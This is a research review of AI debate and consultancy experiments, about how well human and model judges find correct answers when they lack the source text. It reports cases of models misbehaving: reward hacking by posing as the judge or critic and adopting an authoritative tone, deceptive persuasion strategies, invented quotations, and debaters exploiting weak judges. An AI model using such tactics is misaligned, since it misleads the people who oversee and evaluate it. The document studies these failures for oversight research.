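Carro and colleagues hid no text from the 507 people in their experiments. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The tasks are too different to compare this result with the 84% and 88% in the story experiments. About half of these judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, while the judges of the stories usually had no opinion. Both debaters were the same model, with the same limit of 100 words a turn, and the researchers did not give one side a more polished style. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues cite Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues for debates about a hidden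 text, and mention no later human experiment of that kind.

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) is more relevant, because its judges had not read the stories either and the researchers did rewrite one side's speeches. They found a shift of 8.6 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that this fits quite well with the error table from the student debates, even though the table lists only two wrong verdicts due to rhetoric and style.

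Suppose one side in each of the 154 student debates had a style advantage of about 0.35 in log-odds, which corresponds to that shift, and that the true side had the advantage in half of them. Suppose also that judges who ignored style would have been right 84% of the time. Accuracy would then be 88% when the true side had the advantage and 79% when the false side had it.

Over all the debates, style would then cause about four wrong verdicts and prevent about three, so average accuracy would drop by only about half a percentage point. There would be 25 or 26 errors in total, and a coder who could identify every cause correctly would attribute about four of them to style. Michael and colleagues found rhetoric, style or superficial behaviour in three to five of the 24 errors they examined.

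This agreement does not prove that style had such an effect on the student debates. The rewriting by Liu and colleagues changed more than presentation, and the students may have been more evenly matched in style than the calculation assumes. The coders may also have blamed style for verdicts that would have been wrong anyway, in which case the true effect was smaller. But an effect of about nine points would produce an error table in which style hardly appears, because most wrong verdicts would have other causes and the table leaves out the verdicts that style made correct.

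## What an opponent changes when the text is hidden

Both story experiments also tested consultancy, in which judges heard a single adviser instead of two debaters. These judges could not read the story either, so comparing their accuracy with that of debate judges shows the effect of adding an opponent. In both experiments, accuracy was about ten percentage points higher with an opponent. With students arguing, Michael and colleagues found 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4-Turbo arguing, Khan and colleagues found 88% and 78%.

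In the student experiment, judges of debates did better than judges of consultancies, even though they saw less of the story. Consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story and debates 3.5%, because consultants quoted slightly more per round than two debaters together and consultancies lasted longer. Khan and colleagues allowed a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that judges read the same amount and debate could not work better only because its transcripts were longer.

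Who chooses the quotations matters more. In the beacon example, a consultant defending answer B can leave out the line about the drawer, but in a debate the opponent needs only to quote that line. A judge who can't see the text can't easily tell a consultant who is hiding contrary evidence from one who has none. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

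Part of the ten points comes from how these experiments define consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model that could read the stories got 92.5% of the questions right. A judge who simply believed an adviser that good would do better than the debate judges did, provided the adviser could choose its own answer and reported it honestly. The ten points therefore apply only to an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, a harsher condition than people face with most advice.

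### Honest and dishonest advisers

Judges in the student consultancies made most of their mistakes with dishonest consultants, who deceived them 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time, which matches the accuracy of debate.

GPT-4 produced the opposite pattern. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to supply good arguments for the other side. When the consultant was honest, judges got no such clear signal and were left with some doubt. Because GPT-4 lied so badly, an opponent had little left to expose, and judges were right in 80% of its consultancies and 78% of its debates.

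| Adviser and judge | Believed when honest | Believed when dishonest | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, human judge | about 88% | 40% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, human judge | 74% | 13% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, model judge | about 94% | about 86% | 54% | 76% |

The last row in the table comes from the model judges that Khan and colleagues used alongside people. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, their judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The row's figures for honest and dishonest consultants follow from that rate and the judge's accuracy of 54%.

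If a judge believes honest consultants with probability *h* and dishonest ones with probability *d*, and meets equally many of each, the judge's accuracy is

½ + (*h* − *d*)/2.

A consultant with a more trustworthy manner raises both *h* and *d*. If they rise by the same amount, the judge follows consultants more often but is right as often as before. The model judge believed nearly every consultant, so its accuracy was close to chance. It is unclear whether the consultant's manner caused this, because the judge may have just accepted the only argument it was given. Debate limits the harm from such trust because even a very trusting judge cannot believe both sides.

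The model judge's mistakes in consultancy were also consistent. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random errors, so the consultant's case misled this judge in much the same way each time.

Michael and colleagues take their results as evidence that more skilled speakers make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When students replaced GPT-4 as the speakers, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Debate went from 2 points behind consultancy to 10 points ahead, but with samples of this size, the standard error of that 12-point change is about 8 points, so chance alone could explain it.

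The evidence that GPT-4 was a weak liar also covers only one model in 2023. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Neither task involved lying about a hidden story, but judges today may no longer catch a dishonest AI consultant 87% of the time.

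### Choosing the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more directly with best-of-*N* sampling, in which a speaker produces *N* drafts of each turn and a second model picks the most persuasive one. They varied *N*, and used sixteen in the final test with people. The selecting model did not know the right answer, so a larger *N* made speakers better at winning approval without giving them new information or any reason to prefer the truth.

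In consultancy, a larger *N* helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

For debate, the researchers first held a tournament between 20 debaters on 291 questions. The debaters were four language models with different values of *N*, some of which also revised their arguments after criticism. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the scale used for chess players. On this scale, a debater with a lead of *R* points should win with probability

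1/(1 + 10^(−*R*/400)).

Each debater also received separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating.

The same trend appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. It was weaker when GPT-4-Base, a different model from the judge, selected the drafts, presumably because different arguments persuaded the two models. These results cover only model judges, because the trials with people changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of *N*.

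Arithmetic explains part of the difference between consultancy and debate. Suppose selection makes every speaker more convincing by 0.4 in log-odds, whichever answer they defend. A judge who used to believe honest consultants 90% of the time and dishonest ones 50% of the time now believes them 93% and 60% of the time. Accuracy drops from 70% to about 67%, because the judge already believed the honest consultants most of the time, so they gained less than the dishonest ones. In a debate between equally skilled speakers, the two gains cancel and accuracy doesn't change.

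Smoother delivery on both sides could therefore explain the whole drop in judges' accuracy in consultancy, but not the rise in debate, where the correct side must gain more than the incorrect one. Quotations are a likely reason it does. With every model tested, debaters used more verified quotations on average when selection or revision had improved their arguments, and stronger debaters preferred longer quotations. The story usually contains more good lines for a true answer than for a false one, so a debater searching through sixteen drafts has more of them to find when defending the true answer.

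The word limits left little room for length to matter, but the winning drafts may also have been better written. The experiment did not compare drafts with the same quotations but different wording, so it does not measure the effect of presentation. It shows that competition for a judge's approval favoured the truth when both sides could quote a hidden text.

This result also depends on the two sides being well matched. Averaged over the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5 was rated −60, each with sixteen drafts. With that 201-point gap, the stronger model should win about 76% of their debates if each defends the correct answer half the time. When GPT-4-Turbo debated itself, the correct side also won about 76% of the time, so defending the correct answer gave an advantage of about 200 points. On these figures, GPT-3.5 would have a roughly even chance against GPT-4-Turbo when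 defending the correct answer. Its real chance might be lower, because weaker debaters gained less from defending the correct answer.

### When rivals can inform a naive listener

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can rely on information from people who want to influence the decision. In their model, these people can withhold information but cannot forge it.

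A single interested party may be enough to bring out the information if the listener is sophisticated. Such a listener knows what the party wants and what kind of evidence could exist, and treats anything missing as unfavourable, so silence hurts the party as much as disclosure. A judge in consultancy can hardly use this strategy. A judge who has not read about Ilse Marrow does not know that there is a drawer to ask about, and so cannot treat the consultant's failure to mention it as an admission.

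Even a listener who takes every report at face value can reach the right decision if the rival parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a debate has two possible answers, A is right, and the judge is about to choose B. The debater for A could win by showing the judge everything in the story, and wants to win, so they would do so. If both debaters play as well as they can, the judge will therefore not end up choosing the wrong answer. Competition alone does not guarantee this, because two rivals who both preferred B would both keep quiet.

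The story experiments meet the condition about opposed interests by design, because any probability the judge adds to one answer is taken from the other. Both debaters can also read the whole story. But a debater may still overlook the decisive line, and this caused many wrong verdicts.

The rule against forgery covers only verified quotations, not what a debater says about them. Debaters also can't disclose everything, because the amount they can quote is limited. A tight limit does little harm when one sentence settles the question, but Khan and colleagues judged that in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

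Milgrom and Roberts allow the listener to be naive about motives, but assume that the listener would draw the right conclusion from complete evidence. A judge with a weakness for confident speakers might draw the wrong one. In the log-odds model from earlier, Milgrom and Roberts' argument is a reason to expect strong content evidence *c* in a debate, but not a small style term *s*. Tone can still decide a question whose answer depends on an inference that no single passage supports.

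### Training with an opponent

Training can produce tactics that would almost never appear among sixteen drafts, because it changes the model, while selection only picks from drafts the model would write anyway. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters using hidden stories from QuALITY. For debates of several turns, they adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. They also trained a calibrated judge, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, which addressed the problem of the model judge that believed almost every consultant.

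The researchers measured a debater's skill by how often it beat versions of itself from other points in training. When debaters argued against copies of themselves, the judge's accuracy rose with their skill. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only protocol with a significant trend in this direction, even though the experiment included additional forms of consultancy. So the result of Khan and colleagues did not depend entirely on an overly trusting judge.

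Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left the models unchanged and evolved the instructions given to them. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, authority, flattery, emotional appeal and deception. One prompt told the debater to use logical deduction, another told it that its father had died the day before, and a third told it to lie. They tested the prompts against each other in debates about hidden QuALITY stories for 20 generations. In each generation, they dropped the worse half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest, except in a family of deliberately bad strategies, where they dropped the best ones.

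One version of the contest rewarded a prompt for winning debates, while the other rewarded a pair of prompts when the judge chose the right answer. Prompts evolved to win usually did at least as well on new questions as those evolved for truth. Their drop in accuracy from training questions to new ones was also smaller, by up to 13.94 percentage points. In one condition, with a small model and ten questions, the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.892. That figure covers all seven families, including deliberately bad strategies that may have made the relationship look stronger than it was among serious ones.

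The families of prompts also give some idea of what persuades a model judge that cannot see the text. In the run that Reedi and colleagues describe in detail, prompts based on logic led for most of the contest, ahead of flattery and emotional appeal, but deception overtook them in the last two generations. Longer competition might have widened that lead. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can encourage deceptive strategies. An instruction to invent data changes what a debater claims as well as how the claim sounds, so this is evidence about dishonest tactics more than about style.

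An opponent can also help when nobody hides a text. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies more accurately after debate, but their accuracy hardly changed after consultancy (51% before and 49% after). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an opponent during training when no text was hidden. Their model solved hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge saw the full problem and the written solution, so the two models differed in ability but not in information.

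The version without an opponent used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued that it was wrong. The critic's reward was the share of votes that did not accept the answer. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

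Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. It learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

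With a critic, the solver did not develop the same habits, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it was trained on the real answers. The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it would not by itself explain the higher peak accuracy.

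In early trials without a word limit, criticisms grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for length. The solver was right well over half the time in the main experiment, and if the same was true in these trials, most of the critic's wins were against correct solutions. Limits of 50 to 150 words made the contest more even but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. At 150 words, the critic began to use bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, although the solver's accuracy held steady.

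Presentation tactics became more prominent when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic bluffed, invented quotations from a solution the judge could read for itself, and put its claims in bold and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge, even though the solver also used capitals and accusations.

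In most runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only real errors. Late in training it rarely conceded, whatever its instructions, because it was rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Trained debaters have also learned to exploit weak judges in other experiments.

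## From quotations to the whole text

Judges in the story experiments could not open the story, but every quotation showed them a little of it. Michael and colleagues point out that an endless debate would eventually show the judge the whole text. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, and two debaters together could quote at most 500 characters a round, so quoting an average story in full would take 56 rounds. The deductions for that many rounds would total 2.75 points, while a judge who guesses immediately loses only 1. Judges stopped far earlier, after seeing 3.5% of the story in the average student debate and 5.8% in the average consultancy.

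A judge may have only the debaters' word for what the source says, or may also see a few verified quotations, the relevant page, or the whole text. Any increase in access could reduce the effect of the debaters' style, but it is also possible that none does.

### What a verified quotation confirms

Khan and colleagues used software that verified a quotation by searching the story for the same words, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It skipped any passage that the debater had not tagged as a quotation. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations and the debaters to point out when an opponent had not quoted anything.

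Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used a similar check in experiments where versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2 argued about QuALITY texts. In one published transcript, the question is where a character named Dan takes another, Blote, in a flying machine. The right answer is a prison, and the wrong one is a factory that makes time machines. The debater for the factory offered three verified quotations. The debater for the prison relied mainly on a passage in which the machine passes through a barred door, but the software marked it as unverified. The passage may well be genuine, because the check also rejects quotations with harmless copying errors. A judge who followed the instructions strictly would have set aside the best evidence for the right answer.

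Both debaters also quoted the same verified sentence, in which the machine swoops towards a roof that Dan has pointed out. One said it showed the arrival at the factory, and the other said Dan was pointing at a random building. In another transcript, the debater for the right answer quoted one line about a character laughing as evidence of his reaction to two different tricks. The software verified the line both times, but the judge had only the debater's explanation of what the character was laughing at.

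Michael and colleagues helped their judges with this by showing a panel beside the debate that listed the quotations in story order. In the beacon example, the judge would see that the line about the new cell and the drawer comes after the line about the cell running low, but would still not know what happened in between.

### More text does not always help

The share of the story a judge has seen is a poor measure of how much they have learned. Michael and colleagues measured how far each round moved judges towards the right answer, using the rise in the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to it. The rise averaged 0.09 bits a round in student debates and only 0.01 in student consultancies, although consultants quoted slightly more.

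Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote so much because judges have no other reason to believe them. In a debate, even a claim without a quotation gains some credibility if the opponent fails to refute it. This makes debates shorter, but judges also accept some statements without quoted evidence. If the opponent overlooks a confident false statement, the judge may treat the lack of a rebuttal as evidence that it is true.

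Longer debates did not help model judges either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, which let both sides quote more. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed fairly accurate after that, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, got clearly worse. The researchers infer that the debater for the wrong answer became more persuasive as the rounds went on, and they expect this problem to shrink if the debater for the correct answer chooses better quotations.

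### Quotations without prose

Khan and colleagues also tested what quotations and prose each contribute, using GPT-4-Turbo as both speaker and judge. Speakers could write arguments without the quotation system, only quote, or do both, as in the usual setup. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding prose to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side in both debate and consultancy.

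This test comes closer to removing style than any other in these story experiments, because a debater who can only quote has no tone of its own and cannot sound more certain than the evidence. In the beacon example, the judge would have only the early line about the cell running low and the later line about the drawer, and most judges would probably choose A.

But a debater's prose contains claims and reasoning as well as style. The debater for B could write that the new cell was the wrong size for the beacon, or that the drawer scene takes place a week earlier. These claims are false, and a judge might believe them even in the plainest wording. Removing the prose removes such claims along with the tone. It also removes honest reasoning, which some questions need because no single passage states the answer. Debaters who can only quote might also quote more, which would show the judge more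 of the story.

Style probably explains little of the difference in debate, where two copies of the same model wrote roughly equally well. The difference more likely came from the claims that the prose allowed the wrong side to make. Tone may have contributed more in consultancy, where no second speaker could offset its effect.

A cleaner test would vary only the wording of arguments, both with and without verified quotations, to show whether having them weakens the effect of tone. Khan and colleagues instead wanted to know whether the quotation system was worth having, and they kept prose in their main experiments because it is more natural for people to read. They did not run the quotation-only version with human judges, who might find a list of excerpts harder to follow than GPT-4-Turbo did.

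### Unverified quotations and a stock opening

The benefit of a quotation system depends on whether judges heed the marks showing which quotations are verified. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations, despite instructions not to. This could help weaker debaters, who used more quotations that resembled nothing in the story.

An invented quotation adds false content, so believing one is not purely a presentation effect. But the quotation marks may also make it more persuasive, because people and models are used to treating quoted words as evidence. To measure that effect, researchers could show one group of judges a sentence as an unverified quotation and another group the same sentence as the debater's own claim. Khan and colleagues found that an honest speaker's unverified quotations contributed to only 3% of human judges' wrong verdicts in consultancy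 and none of their wrong verdicts in debate.

In the Anthropic experiments, Radhakrishnan let debaters quote as much of the text as they liked, even all of it. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to how strongly a model judge favoured its answer. The amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training. At the same time, the researchers trained the judge to predict the right answer from the arguments. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%. That 67% is well above chance, perhaps because some of the texts were magazine articles about the real world.

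In early runs, before the researchers began to train the judge as well, debaters with the wrong answer also learned to open by admitting that the other answer looked right at first glance, then saying that a closer look at the passage favoured their own. The judge responded well to this opening, although it contains no information about the story. Radhakrishnan mentions this in a comment below the post without giving figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, it is a fairly direct sign that style can sway a judge who has verified quotations but cannot see the full text.

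Once the researchers trained the judge alongside the debater, the stock opening stopped being a problem. The judge still could not read the passage, but it had seen many debates with their right answers, from which it could learn that the opening was no evidence that an answer was right. Some of a judge's weakness for style may therefore come from inexperience with a particular kind of debater, and practice with feedback could reduce it even if the judge never sees the text.

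After training, the judge was still less accurate when one debater was much stronger than the other, but the drop was smaller than before. Unlike Khan and colleagues, Radhakrishnan also found no strong tendency for judges to be more accurate when two equally matched debaters were both more skilled.

### The same judge with and without the source

Khan and colleagues compared their GPT-4-Turbo judge with the copy that could read the whole story, which answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. They calculated that debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with only the question and a judge with the text. But the copy with the text read the story instead of a debate, so no debater tried to mislead it. Its score therefore doesn't measure how well it would have handled a polished speech for the wrong answer.

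*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, used language models as judges to look for errors in texts written by another model. Each judge assessed the same texts twice, once with the source and once without it, under otherwise identical instructions. The study had no debaters, but it isolates source access better than any comparison in the debate experiments.

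One of the texts answers a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. According to the answer, the cost can't be determined from the retrieved passages. The answer is fluent and sounds sensibly cautious, and a judge who saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also had the passages, the same judge noticed that the first passage gives a price range per square foot.

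Kumar and colleagues ran the main comparison on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

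A better judge did not make up for the missing document. The most expensive of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the document, the best and worst scores differed by only 0.022, and the best was 0.19 below the lowest score with the document. Kumar and colleagues caution that three models cover a narrow range, so a much more capable judge might do better.

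### Suspicion without evidence

On a set of news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the errors (84%), so its verdicts improved entirely because it flagged fewer correct sentences. The answer about the second floor fits the explanation that judges without the source believe whatever sounds good, but most of the data do not.

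In the set of 1,100 claims, false alarms on supported claims also fell, from 43% to 15%, when the judge had the document. In error-free answers written from retrieved passages, judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text when they didn't have the passages and 25% to 57% when they did.

Part of this suspicion comes from the task. The instructions named the kinds of error to look for, and on some datasets Kumar and colleagues counted a complaint if it came up in any of three runs. Both choices would increase the number of complaints. A judge with different instructions might be more trusting.

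A debate judge has to choose one of two answers, even if they distrust both speeches. If a judge is equally suspicious of both speeches about the beacon, their suspicion favors neither side, and small differences, including differences in tone, decide the verdict. A judge who flags 80% of correct sentences could therefore still be strongly influenced by style. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, because their judges assessed one text at a time and nobody rewrote the texts to sound better or worse.

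### How much of the source a judge needs

Judges needed only a small part of the source, as long as it was the right part. For 166 answers to questions about retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. It also made more false complaints (3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36), so the result missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

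When they instead removed those sentences and left the other 89% of the source, false complaints nearly tripled. So a judge with most of a text can be worse off than one with a few well-chosen sentences.

This makes the small shares of text shown in the story experiments look less restrictive. A debater who quotes the line about the drawer gives the judge most of what matters in twenty pages. But Kumar and colleagues chose their sentences by a fixed rule, while each debater chooses quotations to win. The debater for B would willingly show the judge everything except the last page. Their test also used retrieved passages rather than stories, and a question about a character's motive may depend on hints scattered over many pages.

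A judge who has the right text may still be unable to use it. Giving judges the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues think the judge could not use a source that long. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo did well on stories of about 7,000 tokens in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In two sets of translations from English, having the source made judges worse at finding errors, by 7 to 11 percentage points.

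How the source was presented also mattered. When the researchers numbered its sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false complaints dropped from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a percentage point. Placing the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. Replacing it with a wrong source of similar length did more harm. The judge flagged more real errors than it did with no source, but its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

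### A reference answer in place of the source

Many automatic grading systems give the judge a known good answer instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the news summaries, where many different answers are acceptable, and on questions with a single correct answer. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy.

| What the judge had besides the text to assess | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
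|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference answer only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference answer | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the single-answer questions, the reference helped even more than the source, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice the match. On the news summaries, a reference alone didn't help, and giving the judge one along with the article removed most of the article's benefit. A good summary can include a fact that the reference summary leaves out, and the judge tended to treat such facts as errors.

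The last result is odd, because the judge still had the article and could have looked the facts up. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it compared the two short summaries instead because that took less work than finding the relevant passage in the article. They did not test this interpretation separately.

If they are right, the same could happen in a debate with an informed judge. Two short speeches are easier to compare with each other than with a twenty-page story. A judge who has the story but mostly compares the speeches would behave much like a judge who can't see it, and would have as much reason to rely on tone. An experiment on source access should therefore record whether judges open the text and which parts they read.

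The studies of reference answers do not settle how a reference changes the effect of style. A reference that gives the one right answer limits what a persuasive speaker can achieve, but it also makes the debate unnecessary. If the reference shows only one of many acceptable answers, judges may favour whichever text resembles it in wording or choice of content, which would be a new presentation effect.

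### Predictions that failed

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the tests and report the outcome of each. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the numerical threshold set for them. They stored the predictions in a private repository with no independent timestamp, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when these were written.

The failures mostly concern the paper's underlying theory, which models a judge as a kind of control system in an attempt to calculate how much information the judge needs. The theory's predictions of which individual items would benefit from the source were almost unrelated to which ones did. The large differences between judges with and without the source held up much better, and they do not depend on the theory.

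In a result relevant to debate judges, balanced accuracy on single-answer questions rose by 0.145 when a judge without the source could not see the question either, although the researchers had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw the answer alone. Perhaps the question led the judge to form its own guess and reject anything that differed, though the instructions for the two versions were also worded differently. A judge is less able to make such guesses about invented stories.

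Some of the other results also depend on how the researchers counted. A small language model decided whether the error a judge described in its own words was the one human annotators had marked. By the model's count, access to the passages raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. By a stricter rule based on quoted words, the share fell slightly, from 95% to 92%, because judges without the passages quoted so much of each answer that they usually included the error. This problem doesn't affect the results on the 1,100 claims, where the judge only had to say whether each claim was supported, or the results on how little of an error-free answer informed judges flagged.

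### Style and source access in one experiment

No published experiment, with people or models, seems to vary both the style of an argument and the judge's access to the source. Khan and colleagues changed the mixture of prose and quotations for judges who never had the story. Kumar and colleagues varied whether judges had the source but kept the wording of each text the same. They describe earlier studies of judge bias that look at the order or length of answers, and say that none deliberately varies the evidence the judge can see. They count Khan and colleagues' comparison of judges with and without the story among the closest to their own.

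A side result from Kumar and colleagues suggests that wording can still affect a judge that has the source. They built a judge from a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another, and gave it the source every time. On answers that stay close to their source, it found about as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, it flagged 96% of the false ones but also 92% of the correct ones. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to paraphrase, because the small model treats a correct statement in new words as unsupported. People and large language models may not share this weakness, since the small model is much cruder.

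The missing experiment would need little new material, because Liu and colleagues already have original and rewritten speeches for their detective stories. Letting half the judges read the story would complete the two-by-two design, as long as the rewriting changed only the style. Model judges could supply the verdicts cheaply, but human judges would need enough time to read the story as well as access to it.

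## Judges with little time

A careful reader needs about twenty minutes for one of the QuALITY stories, so a judge who can open the story but must decide within 90 seconds can't read most of it. If style sways hidden-text judges because they can't check the debaters' claims, it may sway hurried judges for the same reason.

Judges who never see the story can also run short of time. Extra time with a finished transcript lets them think longer but gives them no new evidence. An extra round of debate gives them new evidence, but the debaters choose it. Judges who can read the story can use extra time with it to look for evidence themselves.

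### Ninety seconds with the whole story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read QuALITY texts and argue for one of two answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the text, called snippets. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose an incorrect one, which gave them a good reason to mislead.

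The judges were 194 crowdworkers. They read the question and the two answers at their own pace, then started a 90-second timer, which opened the full text. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the text, so they could read the lines around it. Judges who cannot see the text cannot check the context of a verified quotation in this way.

The judges had only the text in one condition, the text and snippets in another, and the text, snippets and arguments in a third. No judge saw the same question twice. The table splits the questions by whether hurried readers, readers with no time limit, or both had found the wrong answer tempting when Pang and colleagues built the dataset.

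| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Tempting to both | Tempting to hurried readers only | Tempting to unhurried readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Text and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Text, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5. The published dataset has 1,472 pairs of arguments, and three people judged each question in each condition, or about 4,400 judgments per condition. If these were independent, the standard error of a difference between two conditions would be about one point, so the experiment was unlikely to miss a benefit of even three points.

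A little more time would probably not have helped. Judges who had the arguments took a median of 57 seconds, well under the limit, and judges with longer average times were no more accurate. In a pilot with other judges, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same results. But two minutes is only a tenth of the time it takes to read a story.

Parrish and colleagues also found that for every ten extra words in the argument for an answer, judges chose that answer 1.2 percentage points more often, relative to judges who saw the same question without arguments (*p* = 0.001). This comparison accounts for the possibility that writers had more to say for answers that were already plausible. Thirty extra words would add about 3.6 points, or 0.14 in log-odds near an even split, which is less than half the effect of the rewritten speeches in the detective-story experiment.

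Correct answers did not have significantly longer arguments, so length was not a reliable guide to the correct answer. Among the experiments with human judges, this sensitivity to length is the closest thing to a presentation effect in people who could open the source. It isn't a clean measure, because a longer argument may contain an extra reason. No group judged without the text, so the result does not show whether 90 seconds with the story made judges less sensitive to length.

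### Five minutes and a rebuttal

The first experiment had no rebuttals, and a misleading argument may be hard to spot until somebody answers it. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers replied to each of the original arguments. The researchers tried out 32 freelancers as judges and kept the 16 who did best.

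These judges had up to five minutes for each of two judgments, one before and one after the replies. (Michael and colleagues later wrote that judges had 90 seconds in both experiments, but that limit applied only to the first.) A comparison group had the text and snippets but no arguments. Judges could abstain, and under the initial pay scheme this was the best choice unless they were at least 60% sure.

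Under this scheme, judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time in both judgments. Judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the replies and 72.2% after them. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was about 81% without arguments and 78% with them. The researchers then changed the pay so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Both groups abstained more often and were right on 82% to 83% of the questions they answered.

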